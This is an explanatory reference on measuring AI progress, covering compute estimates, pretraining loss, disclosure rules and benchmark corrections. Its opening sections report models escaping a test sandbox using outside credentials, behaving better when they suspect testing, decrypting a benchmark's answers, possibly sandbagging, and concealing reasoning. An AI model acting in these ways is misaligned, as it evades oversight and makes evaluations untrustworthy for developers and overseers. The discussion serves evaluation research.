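A model might misbehave 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects 80% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If its successor suspects 90% of the tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The successor looks twice as safe, though it behaves the same outside the tests.

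Anthropic's recent results show how hard this is to rule out. The company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

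Under the formula above, suspicion alone could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% only if it arose in at least 92% of Mythos 5.2's tasks. The results for Opus 5.5 are some evidence against this explanation. Its outputs expressed suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2's in Anthropic's tests, yet its sandbox rate was 3.3%, close to Mythos 5.2's 3.1%. Better training therefore probably explains much of the improvement.

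A model may suspect that it is being tested more often than it says so in writing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company therefore also examines the model's internal computations, reviews transcripts of its use inside the company and brings in outside testers.

In other tests, a model's awareness of being tested can raise its score. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

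The effect may also explain a disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's biology tests for its High risk threshold showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, and those for its higher Critical threshold showed a small gain. An outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model detected OpenAI's tests and held back. The disagreement alone is weak evidence of such sandbagging, because the two organisations used different tests and another outside evaluator, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses.

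### Why developers withhold details

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Training methods cost a lot to develop, and a rival could copy them from a detailed card. Rivals can also copy a model by training their own on its outputs, which is called distillation. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a measure that stops some users from editing Claude's earlier context, partly to make distillation harder.

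Publishing details of a successful biology or hacking test could help an attacker. Keeping test questions secret also makes the tests more reliable, because it reduces the risk of contamination.

These reasons don't justify every omission. A developer could usually disclose the model version it tested, the number of tasks and attempts, and its spending per task without helping rivals or attackers much. In the o3 case, those facts would have settled most of the argument.

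### What the law adds

Anthropic's September card names two sets of rules that the company follows. One is California's SB 53, which requires the transparency reports described at the start of this reference. The other is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | Public | For regulators |
|---|---|---|
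| California | The model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add their general risk framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the role of outside evaluators | Reports of critical safety incidents, and large developers' summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally |
| European Union | A summary of the training data. For the highest-risk models, also a summary of the developer's safety framework and model report where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks | Technical documentation on request, including the training process, compute and energy use. For the highest-risk models, also the full safety framework and model report |

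In California, a developer can put the required information in its system card. The developer may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The EU code includes a standard form for documenting a model. Some of the answers go to companies that build products on the model, and others only to regulators who ask for them. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the completed form but doesn't require them to.

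Neither set of rules requires developers to publish benchmark scores that outsiders can reproduce. The EU's AI Office can require a developer to disclose exactly how much compute it used to train a model, but forecasters outside government still have to estimate it.

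## Training compute and pretraining loss

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of models whose developers keep it secret, and publishes the estimates in a database. Forecasters use them to work out how much of a new model's improvement came from more compute and how much from methods that use compute more efficiently. If the compute estimate is wrong, this breakdown will be wrong too.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had generally overestimated the training compute of its models. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a more direct record of its progress, the pretraining loss of its models since 2022. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

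### Operations, chips and hours

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text in its training, Epoch AI can count the operations:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations, and calculating how to change the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4. Some models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these N counts only the parameters in use.

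The other main method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can do in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, where it often has to wait for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation at 30% to 50% for large training runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

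Meta documented Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, well enough for both methods. Epoch AI's *Records* gives the two calculations:

- *Operations.* 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.
- *Hardware.* 1,720,320 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two estimates differ by 9%, and they would be equal if utilisation were 43.5% instead of 40%. At the ends of the typical utilisation range, the hardware method would give 5.8 × 10^23 and 9.7 × 10^23, which is close enough for most purposes. Misreading the source could easily cause a larger error. For example, Meta also reported a total of 3.3 million chip-hours that covered more than the 70B model, and using it would nearly double the estimate.

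The 6ND shortcut is less accurate for small models. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, describes a model with 213 million parameters trained on 7.5 billion tokens. The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. About 60 million of the parameters are in word lookup tables, which need almost no arithmetic. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables are usually too small a share of the total to matter.

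For the most important closed models, the inputs to a compute estimate may come from leaks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the same peak speed as above and 30% to 50% utilisation, that comes to between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This range spans less than a factor of two, so the main risk is that the leaked figures are wrong.

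### Compute inferred from test scores

When even leaks are scarce, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It checks the curves by leaving out some of the scores and seeing whether the estimates remain reasonable. It can also combine the result with anything it knows about the developer's chips.

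The method assumes that the developer is about as efficient as the developers of the comparison models. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI used only comparison models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficient. But if a developer had found a way to reach the same scores with a quarter of the compute, the estimate would be four times too high, and the error could not be detected from the scores alone.

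### What the database contains

The database has over 3,500 models, the oldest from 1950. Epoch AI flags a model as notable if it improved on the best known result, had over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, cost more than $1 million to develop, or was historically important. An automated web search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Major models should normally appear within two weeks of their release.

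*Records* gives a count of what is known about 3,731 models:

| Information | Models that have it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilisation, as the share of peak speed that went into training | 63 | 2% |

The 38% includes Epoch AI's own estimates as well as figures from developers, so the share with disclosed compute is lower. The gaps are worst where forecasters most need the data, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the inputs that either main method requires.

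For many entries, Epoch AI adds notes with the evidence and the calculation, as it did for Llama 2 70B. A reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate. Epoch AI also labels each record by its uncertainty, using ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Range | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x | The developer reported the figure, or Epoch AI had to assume only the utilisation |
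| Likely | within 10x | An important detail is missing, such as the precision of the arithmetic |
| Speculative | within 31x | Epoch AI had to use broad ranges or secondhand reports, as for GPT-4 |

A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so it can't show whether a model exceeds a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Such estimates can still be useful in bulk. If their errors were independent, the average (on a logarithmic scale) of 25 speculative estimates would have a 90% range of only about 2x. But averaging doesn't help if most of the errors go in the same direction.

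Epoch AI does some auditing of its data. For example, it uses a language model to sort entries by number format, and found an error rate of 4% on a test set of 192 models. It also invites readers to report mistakes. But an audit can only catch entries that disagree with the available evidence, and cannot recover a number that the developer never published.

*Records* defines a frontier model as one of the top five by compute at its release, while Epoch AI elsewhere uses the top ten. *Records* also includes fine-tuning in total compute, but *Estimation* lists it in a separate column. That difference used to be small, but it matters more now that developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining. When Epoch AI knows only the month of a release, it enters the 15th, and when it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. These approximate dates hardly affect a trend over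 ten years but could distort one over a few months.

### Anthropic's lower figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some used much less. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), forum user backslashN adds that Anthropic's figure includes training after pretraining, so it doesn't leave out a compute-heavy later stage.

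One of the replies to that post shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text for each. The first formula then gives

6 × (650 billion) × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure, he revised his guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate scales with the square of the parameter count, because a larger model is also assumed to train on more text. Overestimating the size by 44% therefore doubles the estimate, and using the wrong ratio of tokens to parameters doubles it again.

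Nesov's original guess was about four times his new one. An error of that size would fall within the range of Epoch AI's "Likely" label, so the disclosure doesn't show that the database's ranges are too narrow. McCandlish's claim that outsiders' errors were mostly in the same direction is more worrying.

People can also overestimate compute by extending an old trend. According to Transformer, each major GPT release had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, a trend that implied about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out that a 10^27 FLOP run would have required at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work. Checking an estimate against the developer's chip supply is a good way to catch such mistakes.

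Anthropic's disclosure is only a rough test of the estimates, because the company gave an upper limit for most of its models and no figure for any individual model. Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders can't check the disclosure, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency. But McCandlish also supports lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP and expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most others, which makes self-interest a less convincing explanation for the disclosure.

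### How high compute estimates hide better methods

To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers ask how much more compute an old method would have needed to match a new model, and divide by how much more the new model really used:

efficiency gain = compute the old method would need / compute the new model used

Suppose last year's methods would need 24 times the compute of last year's model to match a new model. If forecasters believe the new model used four times as much compute as the old one, they will estimate an efficiency gain of 24 / 4 = 6x. If their compute estimate was four times too high, the new model used the same compute as the old one and the efficiency gain was 24x.

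If both compute figures were four times too high, the errors would cancel and the gain would still be 6x. A constant bias therefore doesn't affect the trend for a single developer, but a growing one does. The bias has probably grown, because developers now publish less about their models. A study that compares a well-documented model from 2020 with a poorly documented one from 2026 has most of its error in the 2026 estimate, so it will tend to underestimate how much methods have improved.

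Inferring compute from benchmark scores makes this problem worse. Researchers who do this assume that the developer had ordinary efficiency and attribute any extra ability to extra compute, so their estimates hide part of the efficiency gain they want to measure.

In the post that accompanied the disclosure, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, corrected the compute figures. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

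However, the compute for one training run leaves out much of what it takes to build a model. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. Nesov suggests that one of the Opus models may have learned partly from the larger Mythos. If so, some of its apparent efficiency came from compute that Anthropic had already used on Mythos. The disclosure is good evidence that training runs have become more efficient, but weaker evidence that frontier research now needs little compute.

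### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss measures the result of training directly, so it doesn't require an estimate of compute. The NanoGPT speedrun uses the same measure, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token.

Suppose two models have to predict the four tokens in the line of code "return total / count":

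| Token | Model A's probability | Loss | Model B's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| / | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| count | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 0.83 | | 0.66 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, which is 2.30 for model A and 1.93 for model B. Easy tokens contribute very little to the average loss. In this example, model B is ahead only because it did better on the hardest token.

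### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the cross-entropy loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he calls it log-perplexity. OpenAI measured the loss on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 gives 0.902 for o3, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

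These differences are larger than they look. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability its models gave the right token rose from about 40% to 47%. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began when OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. As thezvi points out, this doesn't show that the lower loss caused the results, because many other things were improving at the same time.

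METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speedup as 4 to 10 times.

The ratio depends heavily on which models are used to measure the earlier rate, because that rate is close to zero. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, which makes the recent pace only 3 times as fast. From GPT-4 to o3, it fell by about 0.004 a year, which makes the recent pace roughly 40 times as fast. Seven is a sensible middle figure, but the safer conclusion is that pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved for about two years and then improved a great deal.

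A straight line also doesn't account for the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss can't reach zero, and OpenAI doesn't know how low it can go. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have removed 35% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.50, and 56% if it were 0.65. Loss should fall more slowly as models approach the floor, which makes the steeper line in 2026 more impressive.

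### Whether the acceleration is real

Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data.

A small sample is less of a problem here than it would be in an opinion poll. Every model has to predict the same text, so an easy sample lowers every model's loss and has much less effect on the differences between them. The choice of text is a bigger problem. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, or on code more like its own, their loss on this sample could fall more than their loss on other text. Pachocki warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

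Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, in a statement quoted by thezvi, reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on the same sample, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If Microsoft didn't train on OpenAI's private code, a model can reach a much lower loss than o3 without training on it, but this single result can't confirm the shape of the curve.

The change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to the larger o200k with GPT-4o. thezvi notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text in fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If o200k needed 3% fewer tokens for this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 with the old tokenizer. That 0.027 difference is more than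 a year of progress at METR's earlier rate.

An uncorrected switch would therefore make 2023 to 2025 look too flat and the later acceleration too large. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 itself unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

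If a tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and the average loss is 0.90 nats per token, the loss is 0.325 bits per byte. If another tokenizer splits the same file into 225 tokens and the average loss is 1.00 nats per token, the loss is also 0.325 bits per byte. Reporting loss per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, though developers would still need to agree on which text to test on.

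Anthropic's loss record is the best outside evidence on Ord's concern, because it comes from different models and doesn't depend on OpenAI's measurements. Kaplan (2026) published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

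An unreleased model from November reached 0.225. The pace from April to that model was about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times the earlier pace. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, since the April model must also have existed before its release. Anthropic's record supports some acceleration in 2026, but nothing close to sevenfold. Much of OpenAI's larger figure seems to come from its unusually slow start.

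### Two years of progress at once

Responding to METR, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was simply catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. The model code-named Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when METR's line bends, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had saved up and then used chips that had been available for some time.

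OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part of it to AI automating the work, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 also fits gw's account.

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or just under 0.06 a year. The pace since February 2026 is a little under three times that average, which is a much smaller increase than the sevenfold figure. The NanoGPT speedrun also slowed once contestants had used up a backlog of ideas.

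These rates give very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at METR's recent rate, about seven months at the long-run average, and about a year and a half at the rate before 2026. If gw is right, it will take longer than two and a half months. But AI's growing role in designing models could sustain the recent rate after the backlog is gone, and a few months of data isn't enough to rule that out.

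### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns later, especially through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives these figures, in which the losses of the two companies are not comparable with each other:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
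| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's November internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the AECI capability score rose by 22 points while pretraining loss barely changed. A forecaster who looked only at loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models and ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Pachocki acknowledges this limitation. The AECI scores also have a weakness, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones.

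In 2026 the mismatch appeared in the opposite direction, when METR found that capability scores had accelerated much less than the fall in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a note of 5 December, suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This could explain both mismatches. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mainly from teaching models to reason at length, and its recent ones come more from pretraining, total capability could rise fairly steadily while the loss stays flat and then drops. METR presents this as a hypothesis and notes that it has had less review than its usual research.

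Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that they would not cross until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that this would make the loss less reliable, since a developer could easily raise it by changing how pretraining ends or by training on a slightly different objective. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost no money by raising it. By contrast, to make a finished model score worse on a capability index, a developer would usually have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

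## Corrections to preprints and benchmarks

Corrections to preprints and benchmarks can change estimates of AI progress even when no AI system has changed, just as Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute changed what forecasters believed about models that were already months old. In June 2026, one such correction roughly doubled some models' reported scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

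### How a paper changes on arXiv

arXiv asks authors who replace a paper to indicate what they changed, according to its help page *To replace an article*. Besides a correction, a new version may be a translation, a shorter edition or an update to a survey, according to *Submission Version Availability*. Someone who keeps trying to prove a famous theorem may post each attempt as a new version, even if the content changes entirely. The site shows the newest version by default, so a forecaster who copies a number should note which version it came from.

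The easiest way to compare two versions is to download each one's source file (the text from which the authors typeset the paper) and run a program that marks every changed line. Late corrections are easy to miss because arXiv omits revisions after the fifth version from its daily email.

A withdrawn paper's arXiv page shows who withdrew it and why, according to *Withdrawing an article*. Authors make most withdrawals, but arXiv's administrators can also remove papers. They have done so for a personal attack and for text copied from Wikipedia's article on redshift.

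Both examples come from WithdrarXiv, a dataset in which Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected over 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024. They used GPT-4 to sort the stated reasons into ten categories, and its choices agreed closely with a sample they labelled by hand. These are the three largest categories and two rare ones:

| Stated reason | Withdrawals |
|---|---|
| Serious error in the facts or methods | 6,018 |
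| Incomplete work | 3,143 |
| Absorbed into another publication | 2,843 |
| Plagiarism | 136 |
| Breach of arXiv's policies | 134 |

Authors withdrew 8.0% of papers in differential geometry and 1.3% in machine learning. This doesn't mean that machine learning papers are more reliable. A broken proof can invalidate a whole mathematics paper, while researchers can often correct a wrong test score in a new version, and the dataset doesn't count those corrections.

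The stated reasons are often too vague to help a reader. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) searched the same dataset for comments that name a specific error someone could find by reading the paper, and found only 1,225 cases.

### The Chinchilla formula

One of the most influential papers on pretraining contained an error that its authors had not noticed. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They used three methods, and then trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla to test their conclusions. The third method was to fit this formula to the results:

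L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit without access to the original data. They used a chart in the 2022 paper that showed each training run as a coloured dot. They read the model size and compute from each dot's position and the loss, to within about 0.01, from its colour. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they left out five whose models were trained on very little text for their size and fitted the formula to the other 240.

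| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original fit had two problems. The first was that the paper rounded β to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise values in comments in the paper's source file on arXiv.

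The second problem was that the fitting software stopped before it reached the best fit. It adjusts the coefficients step by step and stops when the improvements become very small. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all their runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller.

The 2022 paper's narrow confidence intervals suggested an error. It gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs. After they posted the first version of their preprint, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, confirmed the averaging mistake on Twitter. Besiroglu and colleagues added the explanation to a new version in May 2024.

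To see what this changed for forecasts, take the same approximation for compute as before, C = 6 × N × D. The loss is then lowest when the number of tokens per parameter is

D / N = (βB / αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C / 6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the two sets of coefficients give very different plans:

| | Old coefficients | New coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 16 |
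| Parameters | 420 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| Training tokens | 39 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 1.79 | 1.88 |

For Chinchilla itself, the old coefficients predict a loss of 1.92 and the new ones 1.97. A forecaster using the old fit would therefore have expected the loss to fall by 0.13 between Chinchilla and the larger run. Using the new fit, they would have expected 0.09, about a quarter less.

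The correction mattered less to developers, because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with its other two methods. The new fit also recommends around 20 at that scale, so it removed a contradiction without changing the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the advice held up under various changes.

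But the best ratio for very large runs is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP. According to the references in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), Czech and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the second of DeepMind's methods has systematic biases, so agreement between the methods is somewhat weaker evidence than it seemed.

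### The MIT preprint on materials discovery

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which looked like the best evidence so far that AI speeds up real research. The paper described a randomised introduction of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a large US company. Supposedly, those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation, and the best scientists nearly doubled their output.

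According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited the preprint. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it but later took concerns about it to the university, which conducted a confidential review in early February 2025.

MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, published on 16 May 2025, states that the university has no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in Toner-Rodgers's paper. MIT had told him to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper, and when he did not, MIT made the request itself. On 20 May arXiv's administrators marked the paper as withdrawn, citing the validity of the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements. Privacy rules prevented MIT from publishing what its review had found. The Wall Street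 Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* reported that he appeared to have invented the entire study.

More than three months passed between the review and the public statement. The Congressional Research Service report (27 March) and the European Central Bank article (1 April) both appeared in that time. Their writers had no way of knowing that MIT had doubts, and would have found no warning on arXiv's page.

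A careful reader could have doubted the paper earlier, though, without any special access. Months before MIT's statement, a writer at the Good Science Project questioned it after reading the whole paper and its appendices. Among other things, he asked whether a first-year student would have had time to classify 3,000 sets of lab notes by hand in several unfamiliar technical fields.

### Two kinds of error, two kinds of update

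After the Chinchilla correction, forecasters who had used the old coefficients could redo their calculations with the new ones. The training runs were real and still provided information about how loss depends on model size and data.

If Toner-Rodgers invented his data, no corrected result can be calculated from it. A person can invent a 44% gain whether or not AI helps scientists, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and readers should return to what they believed before they saw the paper. A reader who thought it 50% likely that AI tools greatly speed up materials discovery, and moved to 80% because of the paper, should go back to 50%. The reader should not go lower, because an invented study is no evidence that AI fails to help.

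Sometimes a reader can't tell whether the data are real. If this reader gives them a 10% chance of being genuine, the new figure is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%

The reader also has to trace what else the result influenced. A forecast that used the 44% figure directly is easy to fix, but it's harder to correct the beliefs of someone who read several articles that relied on the preprint and counted each as separate evidence.

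### FrontierMath's faulty problems

Benchmarks have versions too, and correcting one can change many scores at once. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI estimated when it first released FrontierMath that 7% of the problems had errors. The true share was about six times as high.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right, but wanted people to review the problems thoroughly before it changed any scores. It released the second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

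Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that model rankings stayed similar but all scores rose. Faulty answer keys mostly lower scores, because a model is very unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the key.

The size of the rise is less certain. The old scores below are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and the new ones are from a secondary leaderboard that Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) quotes.

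| Model | Problems | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |

The corrections could explain the whole rise on Tiers 1–3. Excluding the public sample problems, GPT-5.5 Pro went from 152 correct answers to 250, a gain of 98, and Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in those tiers. On Tier 4, the model went from 19 correct answers to 32, a gain of 13, but Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems. Even if the model had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, at least one new success would have to come from luck or a change in how the test was run, and several probably did.

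The old version also made the best models look much further from the top than they were. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If no model could get credit for those, a perfect model would have scored 57%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4%, so it was probably close to the limit even though the benchmark looked only half solved. A forecaster who extended the old series would have seen a false slowdown, which is also a risk with SWE-bench Verified.

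### A trend across two versions

Combining the two versions in one chart leads to the opposite mistake. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% on the old Tier 4, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new one in June, which looks like a jump of 48 points in about two months. But GPT-5.5 Pro scored 78% on the new version, so Claude Fable 5's lead was about 10 points, and nearly four-fifths of the apparent jump came from the change of version.

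The solution is to run old models on the corrected benchmark. Epoch AI has done this for a selection of notable models, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A trend based only on those scores avoids the break between versions, but it has fewer points and omits models that their developers no longer offer.

The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records an earlier change. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they kept running out, but it reran only some recent strong models. The older scores were therefore obtained under a lower token limit, which makes progress around that date look somewhat faster than it was.

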